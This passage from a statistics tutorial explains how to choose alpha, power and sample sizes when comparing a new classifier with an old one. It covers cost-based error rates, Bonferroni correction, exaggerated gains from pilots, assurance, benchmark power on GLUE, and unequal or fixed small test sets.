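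If the group can still grow more cells, the calculation should also include their price. In the first situation, going from 100 to 133 cells per classifier at alpha = 0.05 halves beta and lowers the expected cost by about €4,900. The 66 extra cells are therefore worth having if each costs less than about €75 to grow, measure and classify.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, made this kind of calculation for medicines. They weighed the side effects of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, which depends on how severe and how common the disease is. They assumed a 50% chance that a drug works, included the harm to patients during the trial, and searched for the alpha and trial size that gave the least expected harm. The best one-sided alpha was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and 1.2% for prostate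 cancer, which is stricter than the usual 2.5%. The later journal version, published under the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Their results for beta are more uniform. In the 2015 calculation, the best power was above 98% for 24 of 25 deadly diseases, so by these costs the usual beta of 0.20 is at least ten times too high for those 24. But the costs are open to dispute. For example, they leave out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs, and including it would favour a stricter alpha.

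The method sometimes gives values close to the conventional ones. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023), the best alpha was 3.2% and the power 83.2%, with 600 patients in each arm.

### How far to trust the costs

The main weakness of this method is its inputs. As Aisbett notes, few researchers choose alpha this way, probably because the costs are hard to estimate and justify. The prior probability is just as hard to estimate, since it depends on which earlier classifiers count as comparable. The BT-20 calculation also assumes that the new sensitivity is either 0.75 or 0.90, but it could be 0.82. The person who chooses the costs may not be the one who bears them. A company selling the new instrument would lose sales if the test missed a real improvement, while its customers would pay for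 a needless replacement if the test found an improvement that wasn't real.

Aisbett proposes testing at several levels of alpha and attaching a different decision to each. The laboratory might run the new instrument alongside the old one if the result is significant at 0.05, and replace the old one only if it is also significant at 0.01. When the ratio of the two costs is the same at every level, the expected cost is a weighted average of the costs of the separate tests. This average is never as low as the cost of using the best single alpha, but it can be lower than the cost of using an "optimal" alpha calculated from wrong assumptions.

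Regulators are becoming more open to arguments based on the consequences of errors. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on trials that use Bayesian methods, which combine new data with prior probabilities. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* lists three ways the draft lets companies define success. One is to keep the one-sided type I error at 0.025, and another is to weigh benefits against risks or use decision theory. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, says that companies must still state and justify their criteria, and evaluate in advance how the design will perform.

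For most comparisons of classifiers, an alpha of 0.05 and a beta of 0.20 are a reasonable starting point, and a rough cost calculation is a good check on them. If every plausible set of costs favors changing them in the same direction, the planner should make that change and write down the reason. This should be done before the test, because someone who has seen a p-value of 0.14 can always find costs that would justify an alpha of 0.15.

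A very large test set is another reason for a stricter alpha. Suppose the old classifier gets 300 of 400 cells right and the new one gets 324 of another 400. The p-value is 0.04, but this result is far more probable if both sensitivities are 0.78 than if the old one is 0.75 and the new one 0.90. It is therefore some evidence against equality, but much stronger evidence against the improvement the group planned for. *Justify Your Alpha*, the article that Lakens and Maier's software accompanies, recommends lowering alpha as the number of cases grows, so that a significant result always favours a difference over equality.

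### Several candidates

So far there has been one new classifier. Suppose the group has five candidates, compares each with the old one at a two-sided alpha of 0.05, and will adopt any that proves better. If none of them is better and the five comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false claim of improvement is

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12

This is nearly five times the 0.025 for a single comparison. The FDA puts the corresponding figures at about 7% for three independent tests and 22% for ten.

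The five comparisons would not be quite independent if they all used the same test of the old classifier. If the old classifier scored low by chance, all five candidates would look better. False claims would therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one false claim would be somewhat lower than 12%, but still too high.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of comparisons. With five candidates, each comparison gets an alpha of 0.05/5 = 0.01. The chance of making at least one false claim can't exceed the sum of the chances for each comparison, so it is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, whether or not the comparisons are independent. At a power of 0.80, each classifier then needs 149 cells instead of 100, and the six classifiers together need 894 instead of 600. With only 100 cells per classifier, the group would miss a candidate with a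 sensitivity of 0.90 about 41% of the time.

The number of cells required per classifier rises slowly as candidates are added, from 170 with ten candidates to 238 with a hundred.

The correction still applies if the group tests all five and reports only the best, because each of the five had a chance to look good by luck. EMEA suggests reducing the number of comparisons where possible, for instance by choosing the critical one in advance. The group could pick its most promising candidate using other cells, such as its development cells, and test only that one on new cells at alpha = 0.05. It would need 200 test cells in all, although it might pick the wrong candidate.

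Alpha needs no correction for multiple tests when a classifier has to pass all of them. If the group will adopt a new classifier only if it improves sensitivity to both BT-20 and MCF-7 cells, a single false claim isn't enough to cause a needless replacement. But the risk of missing a classifier that improves both is higher than the risk of missing either improvement alone. If each test has a power of 0.80 and uses separate cells, the chance of showing both improvements is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. To raise it to 0.80, the group needs a power of about 0.89 for each cell type.

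## Choosing the improvement to plan for

The plan for 100 BT-20 cells per classifier assumes that the new classifier's sensitivity is 0.90. Nobody can know this before the test, and the guess affects the number of cells needed more than the error rates do. In the earlier table of error rates, the strictest combination needed about three times as many cells as the most lenient. The next table keeps p_old at 0.75, alpha at 0.05 and the planned power at 0.80, and varies only the new classifier's sensitivity. The last column gives the power of a test with 100 cells per classifier at each sensitivity.

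| New sensitivity | Improvement | Cells needed per classifier | Power with 100 cells each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1,094 | 0.13 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 49 | 0.98 |

A planner who expects a sensitivity of 0.80 needs 22 times as many cells as one who expects 0.95, mainly because the formula divides by delta squared. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), written for clinical trials, notes that halving the difference quadruples the sample size when the outcome is a continuous measurement. Here, halving the improvement from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplies the number of cells by slightly more, 4.4, because results also vary more at 0.80 than at 0.85.

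The variance also explains why the same gain can need very different numbers of cases. An increase from 0.75 to 0.80 takes 1,094 cases per classifier, but an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 takes only 435. The term p(1 − p) is 0.1875 at 0.75 and 0.16 at 0.80, for a total of 0.3475. At 0.90 and 0.95 it is 0.09 and 0.0475, for a total of 0.1375. The first total is about 2.5 times the second, and so is the number of cases. A classifier that is nearly always right gets nearly the same score on every test set, so a small gain is easier to detect.

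The two gains aren't equally valuable, either. The first eliminates one in five of the missed cells, and the second eliminates half of them.

### The price of a wrong guess

If the group plans for 0.90 and the true sensitivity is 0.85, its power is 0.42 instead of 0.80. The test would then probably fail to show an improvement, even though the new classifier would find ten more cells in every hundred. If the true sensitivity is 0.95, the group has grown about twice as many cells as it needed. Planning for too large an improvement is therefore the worse mistake, because it can waste the whole test and not just the extra cells.

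Beleites and colleagues advise planners to check how strongly the number of test cases needed depends on the assumed sensitivity. In one of their examples, lowering it from 0.975 to 0.96 raises the number from 63 to 117.

The old sensitivity is also a guess. The 95% interval for 19 correct cells out of 25 ran from 0.55 to 0.91, and any value in that range could go into the formula. The effect of a different p_old depends on what the planner holds fixed:

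| Old sensitivity | Cells per classifier if the new one reaches 0.90 | Cells per classifier if the gain is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 62 | 121 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 199 | 76 |

If the group has good reason to expect the new classifier to reach a sensitivity of 0.90, perhaps from another laboratory's results with the same instrument, a higher sensitivity for the old classifier (p_old) makes the gain smaller and harder to detect. If the group instead expects a fixed gain of 15 points, a higher p_old reduces the variance and makes the gain easier to detect. A planner should therefore decide which expectation the evidence supports before varying p_old.

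### The smallest gain worth having

Cook and colleagues distinguish two grounds for choosing a difference. It can be important, meaning that patients, doctors or whoever pays would care about it, or realistic, meaning that existing evidence or expert opinion makes it plausible. They want the difference in a definitive trial to matter to at least one of these groups. They observe that many researchers seem to have chosen the difference for convenience or to fit the budget.

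A laboratory can work out the important difference from costs. In the invented example used for the error rates, a needless replacement cost €400,000 and missing a gain of 15 points cost €100,000. Suppose the second amount is what the laboratory would have gained after paying for the replacement. Fifteen points are then worth €500,000, or about €33,000 a point, so a gain of 12 points would cover the cost of the new instrument. Planning for that gain, from 0.75 to 0.87, takes 167 cells per classifier.

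A significant result would still not show that the gain is at least 12 points, because the test rules out only equality. With 167 cells per classifier, an observed lead of about 8.4 points is enough for significance. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead. For example, the group could require evidence that the gain is more than 5 points. If the true gain is 15 points, it exceeds that minimum by only 10, and the group needs about 218 cells per classifier.

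Labels such as "small" and "medium" are a poor substitute for this reasoning, and Cook and colleagues call them a last resort. By one common conversion, a "medium" effect multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.48. That would raise the BT-20 classifier's sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.88, regardless of how serious the consequences of missing a tumour cell are.

The smallest worthwhile gain may be far below what the new classifier can achieve. If a gain of 2 points were worth having, planning for it would require the group to test thousands of cells, even if everyone expected a gain of 15. Cook and colleagues accept a larger planned difference when it is realistic, but the planner then knowingly takes on a high risk of missing smaller gains.

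### Past improvements

Past improvements are a useful check on whether the planned improvement is realistic. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected the accuracies of new language models and the earlier models they had to beat from 14 papers. They fitted a regression that uses the earlier model's accuracy and the task to predict the gain in accuracy. Gains were smaller when the earlier model was more accurate.

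The average past gain can overestimate the next one. On MRPC, where a model must classify sentence pairs as paraphrases or not, papers that claimed a new record reported an average gain of 0.63 percentage points, but the regression predicted a gain of only 0.03 points for the next record. The average was higher because it included large early gains over much weaker models.

Published gains may also be larger than the true improvement. Researchers are more likely to report a method that did well in their tests, and part of its success may be luck.

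### Pilot results and exaggerated gains

A pilot study measures the two classifiers in question directly, but it can overstate the improvement and make the follow-up test too small. Suppose the group tests each classifier on 25 cells, and the old one gets 17 right and the new one 23. The uncorrected test gives a p-value of 0.03. The observed sensitivities are 0.68 and 0.92, a gain of 24 points, and a plan based on them needs only 43 cells per classifier. If the true sensitivities are 0.75 and 0.90, a follow-up test of that size has a power of 0.45, so it will probably fail to detect the improvement.

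*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence for a drug. In an early trial, the rate of events is 35% lower with the drug, and the researchers conclude that 500 patients will be enough for the next trial. But the true reduction is 8%. The second trial finds no effect, and people say the first result failed to replicate.

This is more than bad luck, because the group would hardly have gone ahead after a disappointing pilot. With 25 cells each, the threshold of 21 points is above the true gain of 15, so any significant lead exaggerates it. The average gain in significant tests is the mean of the part of the second bell curve that lies beyond the threshold t:

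average significant gain = delta + s₁ · φ(a)/[1 − Φ(a)], where a = (t − delta)/s₁

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. For the pilot, the formula gives about 28 points, nearly twice the true gain. Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) calls this ratio the exaggeration ratio, or type M error (M for magnitude).

The same calculation for 100 cells per classifier gives these results, counting only significant results in favour of the new classifier:

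| True new sensitivity | True gain | Power | Average gain when significant | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 points | 0.13 | 14.5 points | 2.9 |
| 0.85 | 10 points | 0.42 | 15.2 points | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 15 points | 0.80 | 16.8 points | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 points | 0.98 | 20.2 points | 1.0 |

If a group planned for a gain of 15 points and got a significant result, the observed gain would average about 15 points whether the true gain was 5, 10 or 15. The result would therefore seem to confirm the planned gain even if the true gain was much smaller.

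van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that this exaggeration always grows as power falls, for any normally distributed estimate without bias of its own. They also prove that if power is below one half, the confidence intervals of significant results miss the true value more often than they should. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives the same ratio of 2.9 for a power of 0.13, which it treats as the median for clinical trials.

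The remedy van Zwet and Cator propose is to shrink the estimate towards zero. Let s be the standard error of the observed gain, and let τ be the typical size of true gains in the field (formally, the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on zero). Then

shrunken gain = observed gain · τ²/(τ² + s²)

In the pilot, s is 0.108. If τ is 0.10, the estimated gain shrinks from 24 points to about 11. Planning for a rise in sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.86 then requires 203 cells per classifier, instead of the 43 required for a 24-point gain. The choice of τ is a judgement, but not shrinking the estimate amounts to assuming that gains of any size are equally plausible.

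Choosing the best of several candidates inflates its apparent gain, even if nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose five new classifiers all have a true sensitivity of 0.75, the same as the old one, and the group tests each on a different set of 25 cells. The best of the five will score 0.85 on average, because the winner is usually one that was lucky with its cells. If the group tests all five on the same cells, their luck is partly shared and the inflation is smaller. In both cases the winner's score is a poor choice for p_new.

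Large preliminary tests can predict the improvement well. Card and colleagues compared 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with separate validation and test questions. Differences between models on the validation questions correlated almost perfectly with those on the test questions (r = 0.99). For 19 models, the validation results predicted a power of at least 0.80 to show an improvement over the previous best, and 14 of them (74%) did show one, close to what the predictions implied. Card and colleagues warn that these predictions fail if developers have tuned a model too closely to the validation questions.

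Cook and colleagues consider pilot trials typically too small to show what difference is realistic, but recommend them for estimating the success rate in the control group, which corresponds to p_old. A pilot with 25 BT-20 cells gives only a rough estimate even of p_old.

### Averaging the power over plausible gains

A planner can assign probabilities to several values of the new sensitivity and average the power over them. O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005), in *Assurance in clinical trial design*, call this average the assurance. It is the chance of success given what the planner believes beforehand, whereas power is calculated for a single assumed improvement.

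*Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Ren and Oakley, 2013) describes a method for obtaining the probabilities, called trial roulette. An expert distributes chips over a row of bins that cover the plausible values. With 20 chips, each stands for a probability of 5%. Suppose an expert on the BT-20 classifier places them as follows.

| New sensitivity | Chips | Probability | Power with 100 cells each | Power with 250 cells each |
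|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no gain) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

(The 0.025 is the chance of a false claim in favour of the new classifier.)

Multiplying each power by its probability and adding the results gives an assurance of 0.49 with 100 cells per classifier and 0.69 with 250. The test with 100 cells per classifier, which seemed to have an 80% chance of succeeding, therefore has only about an even chance. Raising the assurance to 0.80 takes about 550 cells per classifier.

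Adding more cells can raise the assurance only up to a limit. Ren and Oakley point out that a very large trial shows whether the new option is better, so the assurance approaches the prior probability that it is. Here the limit is about 0.90, because the expert gave a 10% chance of no gain.

The probabilities can also come from data. In *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies*, Wilson, Williamson and colleagues (2022) start from a weak prior distribution for a test's sensitivity and add the counts from an earlier study. In their example, a test for a type of pneumonia had identified 16 of 17 patients with the disease. They use the resulting distribution to choose a sample size that will probably estimate the sensitivity precisely enough, but the same kind of distribution could describe p_old in a comparison. If the old classifier was correct on 19 of 25 cells and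 the prior treated all sensitivities as equally plausible, the result would be a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 7. This assumes that the earlier cases resemble the later ones, and Wilson and colleagues suggest giving the earlier data less weight if they don't.

Assurance seems more useful for deciding whether to run a test than for setting its size. Many of the extra cells in the plan for 550 are there to detect a gain of 5 points, which the laboratory may not want. If the planned difference is the smallest worthwhile gain, it isn't a forecast, so averaging over forecasts doesn't give the number of cells needed to detect it. According to *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, researchers have used assurance almost exclusively where the planned effect is an estimate.

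For BT-20, a reasonable plan would use 167 cells per classifier, the number needed to detect the smallest worthwhile gain. The group should then calculate the assurance and, if it is too low to justify the cost of growing the cells, reconsider the test.

### The minimum detectable improvement

Often the number of cases is fixed, and the useful question is what improvement they could show. The minimum detectable improvement is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would show with the required power. Treating the two standard deviations as equal and solving the sample-size formula for delta gives

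delta_min ≈ [z(1 − alpha/2) + z(1 − beta)] · √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n]

The mean sensitivity p̄ and delta_min depend on each other, so the planner has to repeat the calculation a few times. For 100 cells each, starting with p̄ = 0.75 gives delta_min = 2.80 × 0.0612 = 0.172. This raises p̄ to 0.75 + 0.172/2 = 0.836, which lowers delta_min to 0.147. After two more rounds, delta_min settles at 0.15.

The full formula gives these values for p_old = 0.75, alpha = 0.05 and a power of 0.80:

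| Cells per classifier | Minimum detectable improvement |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 200 | 11 points |
| 400 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |

With 25 cells for each classifier, the formula gives a power of only 0.78 even if the new classifier never misses a cell, so no improvement is large enough to reach 0.80. The normal approximation is poor when sensitivity is so close to 1, however, and an exact calculation for a perfect classifier gives a power of 0.90 with the uncorrected test and 0.62 with Fisher's test. Even with the uncorrected test, the new classifier would have to detect nearly every cell for the power to reach 0.80.

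"Detectable" can be misleading, because observed gains smaller than the "detectable" one can also be significant. With 100 cells each, for example, a lead of 11 cells is usually enough for significance.

### Language benchmarks in 2020

Card and colleagues made this calculation for GLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers then used to rank models. For each task, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that the test set could show with a power of 0.80. They compared this gain with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record. All gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy.

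| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

For the first three tasks, the average claimed gain was well below what the test set could reliably show. Card and colleagues suggested expanding MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them from such comparisons. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of 57 claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant.

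These estimates assume that both models answer the same items, which makes small gains easier to detect. For separate test sets, Card and colleagues report a minimum detectable gain of 2.40 points on MRPC, and the formula used here gives the same value. Showing the average claimed gain of 0.63 points would then take about 28,000 items per model.

They also calculated the exaggeration for a test of 500 items on which two models agree 90% of the time. If the new model is truly 2 points better, the power is 0.25, and the average significant result shows a gain nearly twice as large as the real one. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 0.80 and the exaggeration ratio falls to 1.1.

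The models in this study are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any benchmark. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) cites the study as the reason for including a power calculation in a software package for comparing current language models.

### Power calculated after the test

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate the "observed power" by putting the observed difference into the power formula. They hope to learn whether the test was too small or the classifiers are really equal. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this can't work, because the p-value completely determines the observed power. For a two-sided z-test with alpha = 0.05, p-values of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 always correspond to observed powers of about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10, whatever the sample size.

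Of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the smaller p-value, which is stronger evidence of a difference. It is therefore contradictory to treat a non-significant result with high observed power as good evidence that there is no difference, as some people do.

Schmidt, Heimel and Cui (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, give two medical results with the same p-value of 0.71 and the same observed power of 7%. Both are ratios of event rates, where 1 means no difference. One has a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.91, so a large benefit and a large harm are both possible. The other has an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which practically excludes any difference that matters.

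Hoenig and Heisey similarly object to using the minimum detectable improvement after the test. Suppose the old classifier gets 75 of 100 cells right and the new one gets 85 of another 100. The p-value is 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −1 to 21 points, so a gain of 20 points is still compatible with these results. The group therefore can't rule out such a gain just because the test had a power of 0.98 to detect it and the difference was not significant.

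## When the test sets differ in size or the old one is fixed and small

The plans so far gave both classifiers the same number of cells. Often, though, the old classifier's test is already over and its size is fixed. The BT-20 laboratory has old results on only 25 cells and must decide how many to measure with the new instrument. A larger new test increases the power up to a point, but with 25 old cells the power never reaches 0.80, however many cells the new test includes.

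### The formula for unequal test sets

Let r be the ratio n_new/n_old. The pooled sensitivity now lies closer to that of the classifier with more cases:

p̄ = (p_old + r · p_new)/(r + 1)

The two standard deviations become

s₀ = √[p̄(1 − p̄) · (1/n_old + 1/n_new)]

s₁ = √[p_old(1 − p_old)/n_old + p_new(1 − p_new)/n_new]

The manual for Stata's *power twoproportions*, a command in a commercial statistics package, uses the same two expressions. As before, delta has to equal z(1 − alpha/2) · s₀ + z(1 − beta) · s₁. Replacing n_new with r · n_old and solving for n_old gives

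n_old = [z(1 − alpha/2) · √((r + 1) · p̄(1 − p̄)) + z(1 − beta) · √(r · p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new))]² / (r · delta²)

With r = 1, this is the earlier formula. Suppose instead that the laboratory can test the new classifier on twice as many cells as the old one, so r = 2. Then p̄ = (0.75 + 1.80)/3 = 0.85, and the two terms are

1.960 × √(3 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 1.212

0.842 × √(2 × 0.1875 + 0.09) = 0.574

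Their sum is 1.786, and 1.786²/(2 × 0.0225) = 70.9, so the laboratory needs 71 cells for the old classifier and 142 for the new one. Other ratios give the following pairs of sample sizes, all for sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.90, alpha = 0.05 and a power of 0.80.

| Cells for the old classifier | Cells for the new classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 78 | 233 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 71 | 142 | 213 |
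| 50 | about 330 | about 380 |
| 45 | about 620 | about 665 |
| 41 | about 3,900 | about 3,940 |
| 40 | no number is enough | – |

Removing the first 29 cells from the old classifier's test set requires adding 42 to the new classifier's. Near the bottom of the table, reducing the old set from 45 cells to 41 requires adding more than 3,000 to the new one.

When the old test set is fixed, the planner knows n_old but not r. With the options n1(50) and compute(N2), Stata searches for the size of the new test set needed alongside 50 old cells. The bsamsize function in Hmisc accepts the fraction of cases in one group rather than its size, so Beleites and colleagues wrote a small search that tries fractions until the old test set has size 25.

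### Why nearly equal test sets need the fewest cases

Both standard deviations depend mainly on 1/n_old + 1/n_new. The University of York's *Allocation ratios in clinical trials* starts from the same sum. With 200 cells, the sum is 0.020 for a split of 100 and 100, 0.027 for 50 and 150, and 0.046 for 25 and 175. Moving a cell from the smaller test set to the larger one increases the sum, because the smaller set's term rises by more than the larger set's term falls. If both classifiers' results were equally variable, a ratio of r would require (r + 1)²/(4r) times as many cases in total as an equal split. That is an extra 12.5% for a ratio of two to one and 56% for four to one.

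The best ratio for this plan is about 1.15 cells for the new classifier to each cell for the old one, which saves less than one cell compared with equal sizes. A well-known rule, the Neyman allocation, divides the cases in proportion to the standard deviations of a single trial, which are 0.433 at a sensitivity of 0.75 and 0.300 at 0.90. This would give the old classifier 59% of the cells and minimise the variance of the observed difference, but the laboratory would need about 211 cells in all instead of 200. The test's threshold depends on the pooled sensitivity p, and giving the old classifier a larger share moves p towards 0.75, where p(1 − p) is larger. This raises the threshold enough to outweigh the benefit of the lower variance.

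The same effect seems to explain a puzzle on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Splitting the subjects 49 and 31 instead of 40 and 40 reduced the standard error from 0.0891 to 0.0869, yet Stata reported lower power. The post's author suspected that Stata might be pooling the proportions, and its manual confirms that it does. The two standard errors fit success rates of about 0.35 and 0.10. At those rates, the uneven split raises the pooled standard error from 0.093 to 0.100, so Stata's test does lose power.

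For small improvements, the choice between the Neyman allocation and equal test sets makes little difference. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2012) point out in *Optimal allocation to maximize the power of two-sample tests for binary response* that the Neyman allocation reduces to equal sizes when the two rates are close.

A difference in price per case is a better reason to use test sets of unequal size. If the two classifiers' results are about equally variable, the cheapest plan makes r equal to the square root of the old classifier's price per case divided by the new one's. Suppose a measurement costs €80 on the old, slow instrument and €20 on the new one. Then r should be about two. Testing 71 cells on the old instrument and 142 on the new one costs €8,520, compared with €10,000 for 100 on each. Testing 50 on the old and 330 on the new would cost €10,600.

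Epidemiologists face the same choice when they compare patients, who are scarce, with healthy people (controls), who are plentiful. The usual rule is that having more than four controls per patient adds little. *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* (Katki, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) shows that, when the effect is small, using J controls per patient instead of one multiplies the expected difference, measured in standard errors, by √(2J/(J + 1)). This factor is 1.26 with four controls and cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. A study with a power of 0.20 at one control per patient reaches only 0.35 with a hundred.

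Katki and colleagues also found an exception in genetic studies that test millions of associations with an alpha of 5 × 10⁻⁸. A study with a power of 0.20 with one control per patient reaches 0.65 with four controls per patient and 0.84 with fifty. The threshold at that alpha is more than five standard errors from zero, so a 41% increase moves the expected result a long way. The same increase does not move it far at an alpha of 0.05, and comparisons of a few classifiers are much closer to that case.

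### The smallest usable old test set

The table of pairs stops at 40 old cells because of what happens as the new test set grows without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by r gives

n_old = [z(1 − alpha/2) · √((1 + 1/r) · p̄(1 − p̄)) + z(1 − beta) · √(p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)/r)]² / delta²

As r grows, 1/r goes to zero and p̄ goes to p_new. What remains is the smallest old test set that can reach the required power:

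minimum n_old = [z(1 − alpha/2) · √(p_new(1 − p_new)) + z(1 − beta) · √(p_old(1 − p_old))]² / delta²

The tester would then know the new sensitivity exactly, and all the remaining uncertainty would come from the old result. The first term still contains p_new(1 − p_new) because it describes the case where the two classifiers are equally sensitive. If the new one is known to have a sensitivity of 0.90, the old one must also have 0.90 in that case, and its result on n_old cells varies accordingly.

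For BT-20, the minimum is (1.960 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.433)²/0.0225 = 40.3, or 41 cells. The minimum rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller.

| New sensitivity | Cells for each classifier with equal sizes | Minimum for the old classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,094 | 528 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 114 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 49 | 16 |

In the first three rows, the minimum is a little under half of the equal size. So an old test set with less than about 40% of the cases in an equal plan is too small to show that improvement, unless the new classifier's sensitivity is close to 100%. The value of 16 is rough because the bell curve fits badly there.

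The number of new cells also has a minimum. Even if the laboratory knew the old sensitivity exactly, it would need at least 54 new cells, which we get by swapping the two sensitivities in the formula.

### What 25 old cells can show

With 25 cells in the old test set, the bell-curve formula gives the following power to show a rise in sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.90 for each size of the new test set.

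| Cells for the new classifier | Power |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| no limit | 0.65 |

Beleites and colleagues put the maximum at 0.62 after simulating 100,000 comparisons in which the old classifier had 25 test cases and the new one had 100,000, which is effectively infinite. Their figure is more accurate than the formula's 0.65, and anyone can reproduce it by hand.

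With so many new cases, the observed sensitivity of the new classifier is almost exactly 0.90. The pooled estimate is also 0.90, because 25 old cells hardly affect it. This makes s₀ = √(0.90 × 0.10/25) = 0.06, and the threshold is 1.96 × 0.06 = 0.118. The old classifier's observed sensitivity therefore has to be below 0.90 − 0.118 = 0.782. Nineteen correct cells out of 25 give 0.76, and 20 give 0.80. So the test declares the new classifier better if the old one got 19 or fewer right, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

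| The tester claims an improvement if the old classifier got | Probability if p_old = 0.75 (power) | Probability if p_old = 0.90 (false claim) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer right | 0.62 | 0.033 |
| 18 or fewer right | 0.44 | 0.009 |

Even the power of 0.62 is slightly too high, because the risk of wrongly declaring the new classifier better is 0.033 instead of the intended 0.025. The total risk of a false claim still stays below 0.05, because the test can't wrongly declare the old classifier better. Even if the old classifier got all 25 cells right, its lead of 10 points would not be significant. A tester who must keep the risk of a false improvement within 0.025 has to use the next stricter cut-off, 18, which lowers the power to 0.44.

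In the same borderline case, 19 correct cells out of 25, the exact interval included 0.90 but the Wilson interval did not. With an unlimited new test set, the bell-curve test and an exact test disagree in the same way. The minimum of 41 old cells comes from the bell-curve test. Counting outcomes as above, and keeping the risk of a false improvement at or below 0.025, raises the minimum to 49.

By the formula, 25 old cells can give a power of 0.80 only if the new sensitivity is at least about 0.93. Beleites and colleagues calculated the new test set for several classifiers even better than that:

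| Alpha and beta | New sensitivity | New cases needed with 25 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 each | 0.975 | 63 |
| 0.10 each | 0.96 | 117 |
| 0.05 each | 0.99 | 116 |
| 0.05 each | 0.975 | at least 300 |

The drop from 0.975 to 0.96 nearly doubles the number of cells needed, but it amounts to about one extra mistake in 63 cells. With error rates of 0.05, a sensitivity of 0.975 requires a large new test set because the old one must have at least 21 cells, and the laboratory has only 25. Nobody can predict a new classifier's sensitivity to within a point or two, so a plan this close to the limit has little value. As Beleites and colleagues say, a rise from 0.75 to 0.975 means missing a tenth as many cells, a far larger improvement than is usual in this field.

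### Treating the old sensitivity as exact

Treating the old classifier's observed sensitivity of 0.75 as a fixed number would avoid the limit, but it would ignore the uncertainty in that estimate. If 0.75 were exact, the laboratory would need only 54 new cells to test whether the new classifier beats it, about a quarter of the 200 in the equal plan. Many comparisons with a published result make this assumption, because the developer copies the old figure from a paper and calculates the uncertainty of the new one only.

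A tester with enough new cells will then always find a difference between two equally sensitive classifiers, so the risk of a false claim is no longer controlled. Suppose both classifiers have a true sensitivity of 0.75, and the old one's result comes from 25 cells. With a huge new test, the new classifier's observed sensitivity will be almost exactly 0.75. The old one's can't be, because 18 correct cells give 0.72 and 19 give 0.76. If the old classifier got 18 or fewer right, which happens 44% of the time, the tester declares the new one better. The other 56% of the time, the tester declares the new one worse.

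Smaller new test sets are less misleading but still far from safe. These figures come from summing the probabilities of all possible results, for a statistical test that should wrongly declare the new classifier better about 2.5% of the time.

| Cells for the new classifier | False claims that it is better |
|---|---|
| 54 | 11% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| no limit | 44% |

More testing makes the problem worse, because it narrows the only source of uncertainty that the tester has taken into account. In the bell-curve approximation, the risk depends only on the ratio of the two test sets:

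risk of wrongly declaring the new classifier better ≈ 1 − Φ[z(1 − alpha/2)/√(1 + n_new/n_old)]

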